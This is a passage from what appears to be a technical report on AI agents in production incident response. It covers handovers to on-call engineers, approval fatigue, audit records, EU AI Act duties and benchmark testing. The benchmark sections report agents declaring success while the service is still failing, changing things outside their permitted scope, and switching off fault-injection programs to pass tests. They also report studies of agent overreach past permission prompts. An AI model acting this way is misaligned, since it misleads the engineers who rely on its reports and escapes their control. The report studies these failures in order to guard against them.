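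Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If fixed code restarts each copy of the payment service as its memory fills, latency may look normal for hours. The engineer hears about the memory leak only when the copies fill faster than the code can restart them. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor what they control for unusual changes. A person can't do that monitoring instead, because even motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

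She recommended that operators take manual control for a period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. The most successful automation may need the largest training budget, because its operators intervene so rarely. If an operations team sends a few routine incidents to engineers, the engineers get practice and the team tests the fallback.

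### Automating information and automating decisions

Human-factors researchers distinguish four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These closely match detection, diagnosis, decision and actuation.

Eighteen experiments have compared people working with different degrees of automation. A higher degree means that the machine covers later stages or does more within a stage. Some of the experiments then switched the automation off and had people do the task by hand. People with more automation tended to perform better while it worked (average correlation +0.51) and worse after it failed (−0.34). They also tended to know less about the state of the system (−0.29).

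The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. That suggests a read-only investigator leaves an engineer better prepared than an agent that also selects the repair. But results were inconsistent across experiments, and some showed no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 studies were chosen by reasonable criteria, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in complex systems, which they regard as essentially unpredictable.

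Researchers describe two habits that make takeovers worse. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias means following its advice despite contrary evidence, or overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks outside the AI's abilities. Today's models would fail on different tasks, but users would still have to recognise which ones.

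In a 1980 study that Bainbridge describes, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made their own decisions and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

### Approving proposals all day

An engineer who must approve every change, unlike one who is rarely called, gets constant requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

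Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts probably deserve approval, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

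The testers would also have been a poor second check. They caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Adding a tired reviewer after the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study while making the classifier its default, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. An engineer would probably look harder at a command aimed at the order database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people asked at run time approved 96 of 238 actions that overstepped the agent's task and refused the rest. In that study's initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions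 one by one.

Reviews of real code show a slower change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months.

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time until the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

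The comment figures compare each reviewer's first and last tenth of reviews. The time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show that anyone read more carefully. Better agent code could explain some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly. General leniency is a less likely explanation, because approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

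Fatigue also weakens the case for giving an agent more authority. In Malik's Azure system, a low rate of human overrides is one condition for promotion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Tired reviewers could therefore help an unreliable agent gain write access.

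People push back more when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. People may therefore give more thought to one decision about a whole repair than to 20 decisions about its individual commands.

The wording of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. For the payment service, "move one of six copies to release 51; reversible in two minutes" gives an engineer much more information than the equivalent Kubernetes command.

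### Two accounts from on-call work

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro team uses its own agent to investigate faults in the service behind Kiro. In the main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling halfway through. The agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query that produced it. The engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

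The agent's connections to AWS accounts are read-only, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. That percentage is a poor guide to risk, because an investigation with 200 calls would still include about six writes, and one bad write can do damage.

The account is a company's description of its own product. It focuses on one successful case and gives no figure for how often the diagnoses are right. Even in that case, the agent left two explanations open, a production bug and a shortage of capacity. The engineer, who had just woken up, still had to make the hardest judgement, which was whether to repair the bug or escalate.

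Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, gives a less enthusiastic account in his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. He considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, it investigated a rise in server errors and found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported a bug to another team.

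Claude does much worse at separating cause from correlation. Anthropic's servers cache the work they have already done on each prompt. When they lose the cache, they have to repeat that work, and the graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude kept concluding that demand had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says written instructions fix this case but not the other 99 in which Claude would make the same kind of mistake. A new colleague would probably believe Claude's explanation, which is how automation bias would affect a real incident.

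These are one engineer's anecdotes, and newer models may well do better. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder to failures in the company's software-testing pipeline. When about 44 tests stopped running, Claude found that they had disappeared after somebody turned on a feature flag that morning. Palcuie, too, recommends Claude for finding changes that coincide with a failure.

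He worries that engineers will lose skill. He asks what an engineer learns from approving a rollback that Claude suggested and that works. Experienced responders know which explanations to distrust because they have made mistakes before, and junior engineers may no longer get the easy incidents on which to make those mistakes. This is a prediction, in line with Bainbridge's argument. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the reviewers' visible effort fell over time, but that doesn't show that they became less able. To measure skill loss, a team would have to test its engineers without the agent, before and after several months of using it.

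### What a good handover contains

A handover should give the engineer a working picture of the incident quickly without making one explanation look more certain than it is. For the payment service, a handover at 14:52 might contain:

| Item | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Response time is 1.8 seconds; all six copies run release 52; fixed code is limiting retries | Working from an old picture |
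| Actions taken and undone | At 14:31, moved one copy to release 51; at 14:40, reversed this after payments on that copy failed | Repeating a failed repair |
| Rival causes | Release 52, 60%; traffic surge, 30%; slow database, 10% | Adopting the agent's favourite too early |
| Missing evidence | No database logs have arrived since 14:25 | Treating silence as health |
| Time left | Memory will run out at about 15:30 | Investigating for too long, or rushing |
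| Default | If nobody accepts by 15:02, call the wider team; if they don't accept either, enter the holding state at 15:17 | Everyone waiting for someone else |

Zhao and colleagues recommend separating observed facts, inferences and proposed tests. "Memory is at 88%" is a fact, "the release caused it" is an inference, and "compare memory with the number of orders" is a test that the engineer can run. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) also recommends recording the hypotheses the agent rejected, so that the engineer can avoid investigating them again or notice that the agent dismissed one too soon.

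Showing reviewers the evidence has some experimental support. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant history. Assembling that history into a statement of what the action would cause was associated with a further reduction and faster decisions, though the size of this extra benefit was very uncertain. The paper also warns that a confident but mistaken summary could create automation bias. Each claim in a summary should therefore link to its evidence, and the summary should show where evidence is missing.

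Palcuie uses a similar rule for incident reports. Claude inserts a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and the report is not official until people have resolved every to-do. He calls summaries for the next shift the most straightforward gain, because a colleague can read one paragraph with links instead of 200 to 400 messages.

### Before or after seeing the agent's answer?

Even a list of causes written in good faith can narrow what the engineer considers. Siddique calls this the competence shadow and models it for safety analysis, where engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a product. The model is theoretical and uses illustrative values that nobody has measured in such work.

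Let *h* be the share of problems a person finds unaided and *a* the share the AI finds. If the person starts from the AI's list, the expected share found is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *t* × *h*,

where *t* is the share of the usual working time that the person still has, and *s* is the share of their ability that the shadow leaves. Siddique sets *s* at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The person considers 80% of the possibilities, spends 30% of the effort looking beyond the AI's list, and keeps 70% of the findings that the AI didn't share. With *h* = 0.85, *a* = 0.65 and *t* = 0.6, the result is 68%, well below the 85% the person would find alone.

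If the person works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the share is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.7 × 0.7 × *a*,

or 90%. One 0.7 is the part of the AI's ability that survives seeing the person's list, and the other is the share of its suggestions that the person accepts. A third arrangement, in which three people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, reaches 88%. With only one person, which is the usual number on call at night, the same formula gives 84%.

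The advantage of working first depends on having time. Siddique's definition applies time pressure to the person's first analysis, but the formula above leaves it out. Including it lowers *h* from 0.85 to 0.51 and changes the ranking. A stronger agent changes the ranking further. The second column of figures uses 87% for the stronger agent, close to the best model's score in Bi and colleagues' tests of fault location.

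| Arrangement | AI finds 65% alone | AI finds 87% alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, person has 60% of the usual time | 68% | 88% |
| Person first, with full time | 90% | 91% |
| Person first, with 60% of the usual time | 67% | 72% |

The figures are only a guide here, because naming one faulty service is a different task from listing every hazard. They still suggest that an engineer should see the agent's diagnosis at once when the service is failing fast and the proposed repair is easy to undo. For a database failover, where a mistake could take days to fix, it makes more sense for the engineer to form a view before seeing the diagnosis, if the service can wait. An easy compromise would be to show the engineer the telemetry, ask for a suspected cause in one line, and then reveal the agent's ranking.

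### How many incidents can one person handle?

A good handover is no use if the engineer is busy with another incident. A simple queueing formula shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If each escalation takes an average of *m* minutes and keeps the engineer busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before the engineer can start on a new one is

*m* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

Suppose escalations arrive at random, independently of each other, and vary widely in length, with an average of 30 minutes. If one arrives about every seven hours (0.15 an hour), the engineer is busy 7.5% of the time and the average wait is about two and a half minutes. If the agent loses its authority and ten times as many incidents reach the engineer, the average wait rises to 90 minutes. With 20 times as many, the queue never stops growing. Real incidents tend to arrive in clusters, which makes the waits longer.

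Grouping escalations helps more than asking engineers to hurry. The Kiro team's agents share a record of what they have already escalated, so when ten agents see the same incident, they file one ticket with the team responsible for the fault. Approving changes also adds to engineers' workload. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google write that human code review can't keep pace with the amount of code machines now produce. A company that requires approval for every agent action should expect its reviewers to fall behind too, and should count approvals when it decides how many engineers to put on call.

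### Tools that fail with the service

Even an engineer who is free, practised and well briefed can't take over without access to the system. In October 2021, a command given during routine maintenance disconnected Meta's data centres, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours. The failure also cut off engineers' normal remote access and disabled many of the internal tools they would have used to repair it. Meta had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

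Bainbridge foresaw that operators who had learned to work with computer-generated displays would be in trouble if they lost the displays in an emergency, so she supported a proposal to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel. For the payment service, the equivalent would be a login, a console and a way to call colleagues that don't depend on the payment service or on the cloud region it runs in. The engineer also needs a copy of the service map and the repair guides outside that region.

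The agent is one of the tools that can become unavailable. When Claude is down, Palcuie's team has to fix it without using it. Since early 2026, Palcuie has usually turned to Claude before his monitoring dashboards, so during those outages he has to go back to his older way of working.

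## What must be recorded so that a decision can be audited?

The record must let an auditor who wasn't there reconstruct what each component saw, what it concluded, which rule allowed each action, who approved it, what changed and whether the service recovered. For example, when the engineer accepts the call at 14:52, the agent has already tried one repair and reversed it. Once payments are working again, somebody has to find out why that repair failed and whether the agent may try it again next week.

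Du and colleagues recommend logging every tool call with its arguments and result in a searchable form. A tool call doesn't show who authorized it, so the record should also name the agent and the person who delegated the task, as in the system Malik and colleagues describe.

### A sample record

A short record of the failed repair might look like this. All five entries carry the same incident number.

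| Time | Component | What it received | What it concluded or did | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:22 | Detector, version 3 | Response times since 13:00 | Payment has been slow since 14:20 | Alert rule 4 |
| 14:28 | Diagnosing model, prompt 12 | Memory readings, release history; no database logs after 14:25 | Release 52, 60%; traffic surge, 30%; slow database, 10% | Read-only role |
| 14:30 | Rule table, version 9 | The diagnosis; list of compatible releases, dated 13:00 | Requested release 51 on one copy | Rule 7: one copy of six needs no approval; delegated by the on-call engineer |
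| 14:31 | Actuating code, version 5 | The request; copy 1 on release 52 | Saved the old state; moved copy 1 to release 51 | Gate policy, version 31 |
| 14:40 | Verifier, version 2 | Payments on copy 1 failing since 14:31 | Returned copy 1 to release 52; service not recovered | Undo rule 2 |

Nobody approved this particular rollback, so the record names the standing rule and the person who delegated the authority.

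### A fault that no single entry shows

The repair failed even though each component followed its rules. At 14:10 a deployment tool had changed the format of a table in the order database, and release 51 can't read the new format. The list of compatible releases predated the change. No component checked for the database change, so none of the five entries records it.

Splitting the agent makes this audit easier in one way. The rule table had to receive the list as an input, so the list and its date are in the record. A single agent might have assumed that release 51 would work and never recorded the assumption.

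But splitting can also leave no team responsible for a fault, since each can show that its own entry is sound. Somebody has to be responsible for reading the entries together. A shared incident number, a common clock and a timestamp on every fact make this easier. An auditor who sorted the facts by age would soon notice that the list was 90 minutes old when the rule table used it.

The entries also show that the undo came nine minutes after payments began to fail. One copy handles 20 calls a second, so about 10,800 payments failed in that time.

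### Replaying the incident with one output corrected

To find out how much each component contributed, an auditor can replay the incident, replace one component's output with a correct one, and let the later components run as before.

| Output corrected | What happens in the replay | Failed payments on copy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same rollback and undo | 10,800 |
| The diagnosis names release 52 with certainty | The same rollback and undo | 10,800 |
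| The list includes the 14:10 change | The gate rejects the rollback | 0 |
| The verifier checks payments after one minute | The undo happens at 14:32 | 1,200 |

The outdated list caused the failure, and the slow verifier made it nine times as large. The language model did not contribute, though many people would suspect it first.

In practice, recorded telemetry is valid only up to the point where the replay departs from what happened. If a corrected component chose to limit checkout's retries instead, no recording would show the result, and the auditor would need a test copy of the service. A language model may also answer differently each time, so the auditor has to repeat the replay and compare failure rates. If the repair fails in 18 of 20 replays with the original output and in 3 of 20 with the corrected one, the original output probably contributed to the failure.

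Testing one correction at a time can also miss faults that occur together. Suppose the code that reads the list also had a bug that made it treat every release as compatible. Correcting only the list or only the code would then change nothing, so neither fault would be detected. Testing every combination of five components takes 31 replays, not counting repeats.

A replay shows which component's output made a difference, but that component isn't always the one to repair. If a broken log collector reports "no errors", a diagnosing component that relies on that report may give the wrong answer even though it is working correctly. The auditor should also ask whether each output was reasonable given what the component had received.

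### Why the model's explanation is not proof

The diagnosing model will usually write a paragraph explaining its conclusion. But it generates that paragraph like any other text, and the reasons in it may not be the ones that led to that conclusion.

The explanation may also be wrong about the incident. Zhao and colleagues report that agents in the OpenRCA 2.0 tests sometimes named a correct service without a verified causal path. Even a correct causal path shows only that the explanation fits the incident. The model may still have picked release 52 because it was the newest and cited the memory readings afterwards.

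An auditor can test whether an explanation reflects what influenced the diagnosis by changing the evidence. If the explanation cites high memory use, the auditor can rerun the diagnosis with normal memory readings. If the model still gives release 52 a 60% chance of being the cause, the memory readings probably had little influence. The auditor can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the order of the releases, and see whether the diagnosis changes. These tests take time, so a team might reserve them for serious incidents. For other incidents, it can check the explanation against the logged queries and their results.

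### Versions, gaps and tampering

Replaying a decision requires the components as they were when it was made. Zhao and colleagues want studies of operations agents to record versions, prompts, data formats, permissions, random seeds and a snapshot of the agent's knowledge, and an audit requires the same information. They point out that an agent's tools can change while the model's name stays the same. A change in log format between releases can look like a change in the service's behaviour, so the record should include the version of the software that produced each piece of evidence.

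Access rules could also change during an incident, because in Malik and colleagues' system a new rule takes effect within 30 seconds of approval. The teams keep their rules in Git, a version-control system that stores every earlier text and its approval history, so an auditor can recover the rule that applied at 14:31. But an outside company may withdraw an old model, so the record should contain the model's output as well as its version.

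The 14:28 entry marks the database logs as missing. To document such gaps more fully, Zhao and colleagues propose a ledger that records each query's hypothesis, the period it covered, the source's version, the cost and whether the result was complete. An auditor can then distinguish a poor investigation from an incident that the available data couldn't explain. The ledger also helps correct for the way a component that produces a lot of telemetry can look more suspicious than one that produces little.

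The components must not be able to alter these entries. Malik and colleagues call their audit trail immutable but don't explain what enforces this. One common method is to chain the entries together. If *r*ₙ is the newest entry and *H* is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, the system stores

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

Each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere can detect the change.

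The chain can't stop a component from writing a false entry, so it is safer for the gate and the platform to record requests and changes themselves, using a credential that no component holds. The records should also be stored outside the region that the agent is repairing, or the evidence could be lost in an outage.

### Six questions before raising authority

Zhao and colleagues propose six questions for reviewing an agent before it receives more authority. The answers below are for an agent that would be allowed to roll back the payment service without approval.

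| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which entities and periods support each claim? | Memory on all six copies, 13:00 to 14:28 |
| Which tools can the agent call? | Telemetry queries, release history and the rollback tool |
| Which calls change the service? | Only the rollback and its undo |
| How does the agent represent uncertainty, and when does it decline to answer? | It gives a probability for each cause, and calls an engineer if the data can't separate them |
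| What verifies recovery, and what triggers an undo? | Latency and successful payments on the moved copy; an undo if either fails |
| What level of testing supports this authority? | Live trials on one copy, which support one copy but not six |

They recommend machine-readable answers where possible, because permissions, tools and service ownership change faster than prompts do. A program could then compare the answers with the live configuration every night and report any difference.

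The failed rollback shows how a team could answer all six questions and still miss a problem. The team had stored "Release 51 is compatible" as a setting, although it was a claim that needed evidence, so a reviewer might never have asked about it. The questions also don't cover whether an engineer is available and able to take over.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For the payment service, the main claim might be that the agent can safely move one copy to an earlier release without approval. It could rest on three narrower claims:

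- The gate never lets the agent move more than one copy, as tests with forbidden requests show.
- The gate rejects releases that can't work with the current database.
- The system undoes a failed rollback within two minutes, as drills show.

The record of the incident contradicts the last two. The team should therefore withdraw the permission until it fixes the list and the verifier, even though the agent diagnosed the fault correctly.

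Zhao and colleagues would write a case of this kind for each operational result, recording the objective, facts, causal argument, alternatives, policy checks, approved action and verified outcome. Researchers could then see whether an error came from missing telemetry, a bad inference, an outdated repair guide, an unsafe tool or a faulty recovery check. They could also penalise an unsupported attempt to change the service more heavily than an unnecessary query.

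The main weakness of an assurance case is that its writer chooses what goes into it. Zhao and colleagues warn that an expert may accept a recommendation because the cited records look familiar, even when the system never collected the contrary evidence. A second person should look for what the writer left out.

#### A single figure for the remaining risk

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, go further, proposing to calculate how much risk remains once controls are in place. They describe a failure as a path through seven layers, including data, computing, actuators and time. At each step something is corrupted, delayed, omitted, replayed or misused through its connection to something else. The failed rollback would begin with an omission in the data (the outdated list) and end with a delay (the late undo).

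Each path receives a score,

*R* = (*F* × *R*ᵢ × *E* × *S* × *A*) / *K*,

where *F* is how often the threat arises, *R*ᵢ how exposed the path is, *E* how easy it is to exploit, *S* how severe the final result is and *A* how far the damage spreads. *K* measures the controls. It is the probability of a catastrophe within a set time without them, divided by the probability with them. If a gate cuts the chance that a rollback loses orders within an hour from 8% to 2%, *K* is 4 and the score falls to a quarter.

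*K* comes from a model in which the system moves at random between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. To calculate it, a team has to estimate how quickly it detects and contains a failure, and audit records can supply those times.

The other terms are harder to defend. In simulations, a warehouse robot scored 2,563,283 and a banking agent 966,412, a ratio of 2.65. The severity and spread values that the researchers assigned to the two systems already differed by a factor of 2.64, and the remaining terms almost cancelled out, so the comparison mostly reflects those assumptions. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are uncalibrated and suitable only for comparison, and that the model treats the terms in the numerator as independent.

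They also leave multi-agent systems, where controls overlap, to future work. Suppose a gate and a verifier in a split system each cut the risk to a quarter. Multiplying their effects gives a *K* of 16, but the true value could be 4 if both rely on the same outdated list and miss the same failures.

A separate penalty in the method may be more useful to operations teams. It adds up the expected time a system spends in a degraded state that nobody can observe. The penalty was negligible over the simulations' 0.75-second window but became the largest term in runs covering a 12-hour hospital shift. For the payment service, it would count the time without database logs as a risk in itself. The overall score could help a team compare two designs on the same failure path, but it isn't a sound basis for granting write access.

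### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so an operations team has to decide for itself what to log.

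Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. An engineer who can stop the system but doesn't know the current state of the incident would meet only part of this requirement.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the dates no longer depend on technical standards being ready.

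Most agents that look after an online shop will probably fall outside these duties. For critical infrastructure, the 2024 text of Annex III covers only safety components, in areas such as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and electricity supply. Under the new definition, a safety component either is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. According to the regulation's recitals, a system meant solely for service efficiency or automation doesn't have a safety function. An agent that keeps a power grid's control software running could still qualify under the second part of the definition, even if its maker sells it as an efficiency tool.

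A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing an agent's model might well count as a significant change.

Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP. That minimum is short for operations, because a service with three database failovers a year would need almost six years to collect the 17 successful cases in the earlier example.

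The rules differ again for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The 2026 regulation moves machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and requires the European Commission to add matching ones, including for logs, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published security principles for AI in operational technology, which call for human oversight and failsafes. Thapa and colleagues add that a system in critical infrastructure should remain auditable even with degraded telemetry and under emergency time pressure. They note that operators often depend on vendor-controlled models they can't inspect. Such operators may need contracts that require vendors to disclose model versions and changes, or part of the audit record will be missing.

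## How can the components and the fallbacks be tested?

The failed rollback of the payment service relied on a list that was 90 minutes out of date. The team could have found this weakness by changing a table format in a test copy of the service and requesting a rollback. Testing a split system consists largely of deliberately causing such failures and watching what each component does.

### The evaluation ladder

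Zhao and colleagues arrange test settings in a sequence that adds real incidents, then a service that reacts to the agent, and finally a risk to customers.

| Rung | What the team does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Runs components on saved telemetry with known answers | Which method is more accurate | What an action would do |
| Replay | Feeds past incidents through the system | Accuracy on the company's own faults | What would have followed a different action |
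| Sandbox | Injects faults into a working copy of the service | Whether repairs, undo and fallbacks work | How often natural faults would defeat them |
| Shadow mode | Runs the system on live incidents without write access | False alarms, data gaps, needless escalations | Whether its proposed repairs would have worked |
| Canary production | Allows one narrow, reversible action in part of the live service | Recovery and harm from that action | Anything about larger or different actions |

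Their rule is that a claim may never go above the highest rung a team has actually tested.

Replay gives the agent some hindsight. The records of an old incident contain the data that engineers thought worth saving, often because it turned out to matter, and companies document only the incidents they noticed. Shadow mode removes the hindsight but may not reveal whether the agent's proposal would have worked. If the agent proposes a rollback at 14:30, an engineer limits checkout's retries at 14:32, and the service recovers, nobody learns whether the rollback would have fixed it.

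Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence for each system they survey.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An untested design | Excluded from their audit |
| E1 | Public or constructed test data, including injected faults | STRATUS |
| E2 | Past production incidents, evaluated offline | A model that proposed causes for over 40,000 incidents from their titles and summaries |
| E3 | A user study, shadow mode or deployment | Nissist |
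| E4 | A forward-looking production comparison of recovery and harm | Narya |

The grades don't follow the ladder exactly. Sandbox testing is a higher rung than replay but is graded only E1 because its faults are artificial. E3 evidence shows that people use a system, not that incidents end sooner or do less damage. Twelve of the 22 audited systems have E3 evidence, most of it for advice or investigation.

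An evidence grade applies only to the component tested. If a company deploys a log collector but tests its diagnosing model only on old incidents, the evidence for the model is still E2. Each component of a split system can therefore have a different grade, and the whole chain needs its own grade.

### AIOpsLab and ITBench

AIOpsLab runs demonstration applications on Kubernetes, sends them traffic, injects a fault, and gives the agent tools to read telemetry and change the system. It scores detection, localisation, root-cause analysis and repair as separate problems. ITBench has similar live scenarios and others on security compliance and cloud costs.

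AIOpsLab and ITBench both have lenient tests of success. A repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026, *Incident-Arena*). An agent that deleted the queue of delayed payments could pass either test.

Scores have risen quickly. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of its reliability scenarios. Clark and colleagues have since moved 34 problems from the two environments into SREGym, where three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed and repaired 58% to 64% of them.

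A separate version of ITBench tests only diagnosis, using saved snapshots. On Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The best score in May was 47%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). An answer scores only if it includes every true cause, and it loses marks for each wrong addition, so an agent that names the only true cause and one symptom gets half marks. Longer investigations don't necessarily help. Hugging Face reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B took 58 turns and scored 37%.

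Fu and colleagues built a stricter test of repair, with 20 tasks on three realistic applications. A run must pass two gates. The outcome gate checks that the service stays within healthy limits while traffic continues. The safety gate restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the repair lasts, the data is intact and the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, passed both gates in 64.3% of its runs.

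The ten models had 1,948 failed runs in total, some with several faults. In 782 runs the repair didn't last, in 756 the agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits, and in 448 the agent changed something it wasn't allowed to change.

In 672 runs the agent made every change in the reference solution and still failed. About half of these runs failed only because the service hadn't recovered when the agent stopped. Most of the others broke a safety rule, often because the agent kept adjusting settings after it had fixed the fault. A separate verifier with fixed criteria might have prevented many failures of both kinds, although Fu and colleagues didn't test one.

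### Why injected faults are easier than natural ones

An injected fault usually starts alone, at a definite moment, in a system that was healthy until then, and its true cause is normally on the list of candidate causes. Natural faults can grow for weeks, overlap, or begin with an outside supplier whose systems the agent can't inspect.

Some tests inject a symptom without an underlying fault. For example, when a tool drops network packets, there is nothing to repair, and the only remedy is to stop the tool. Clark and colleagues found that six of 36 ITBench scenarios use such a tool. In both AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent can find the program that injects the fault and switch it off. ITBench-AA penalises an answer that lists the tool's controller as a cause, even though the controller did cause the failure.

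SREGym includes 13 problems of types missing from the older environments, such as failing disks and self-sustaining overloads. The table shows results from runs without background disturbances.

| Agent | Older problems, diagnosed and repaired | New kinds, diagnosed and repaired | Older problems, repaired | New kinds, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 63.7% | 17.9% | 83.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Code | 60.8% | 28.2% | 71.6% | 74.4% |
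| Codex | 57.8% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 41.0% |

Diagnosis worsened the most. When a disk returned occasional read errors, every run of STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the problem to the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk. Claude Code still repaired the new kinds of failure about as often as the old ones.

These figures come from only 39 runs per agent, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Claude Code's combined score on the new kinds rose from 28.2% (11 runs) to 48.7% (19 runs) when disturbances were added, and it would be odd if the disturbances really helped.

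SRE-Marathon comes closer to production in its choice of faults. Tian and colleagues based the mix on a study of severe incidents at a large cloud service, where code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of the incidents. The code faults arrive as plausible changes that pass the service's own tests. But each fault lasts only minutes and the agent runs every two minutes, so the agent gets only a handful of chances to repair it. Real faults usually stay until somebody repairs them, so the short duration makes the test harder than production but not more realistic.

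### A test plan for a split system

The tests below use the payment service. Most belong in a sandbox first, where a failed test costs nothing.

#### Each component alone

| Component | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | A busy but healthy sales day | No alert |
| Diagnosing model | A past incident with the true cause removed from the candidate list | It reports that it can't establish the cause and names the missing evidence |
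| Rule table | Two causes with almost equal probabilities | It asks for another query |
| Gate and actuating code | A request to move all six copies at once | The gate refuses, and all six copies stay as they were |
| Verifier | A correct repair, then no repair at all | It passes the repair and fails the empty one |

Few benchmarks include cases like the healthy sales day, in which the right answer is to change nothing. Of the 13 that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench fully includes such cases, and it has 195. On most of the others, an agent that always finds something to repair would lose no points for doing so.

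The gate test has to examine the copies themselves, because a log entry would read "refused" whether or not the gate blocked the action. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a review step can record a rejection without blocking the action.

#### Each handover

At each of the four handovers, a message can be wrong, late or missing.

| Handover | Wrong | Late | Missing |
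|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to diagnosis | The start time is in the wrong time zone | The alert arrives after the service has recovered | Customers complain but no alert arrives |
| Diagnosis to decision | It blames checkout with 90% confidence | An engineer has installed release 53 in the meantime | The model's provider has an outage |
| Decision to actuation | It requests a release that can't read the database | An engineer has taken over the incident | The request disappears on the way |
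| Actuation to verification | It reports a rollback that stopped halfway | The report arrives after a second change | The actuating code crashes after making the change |

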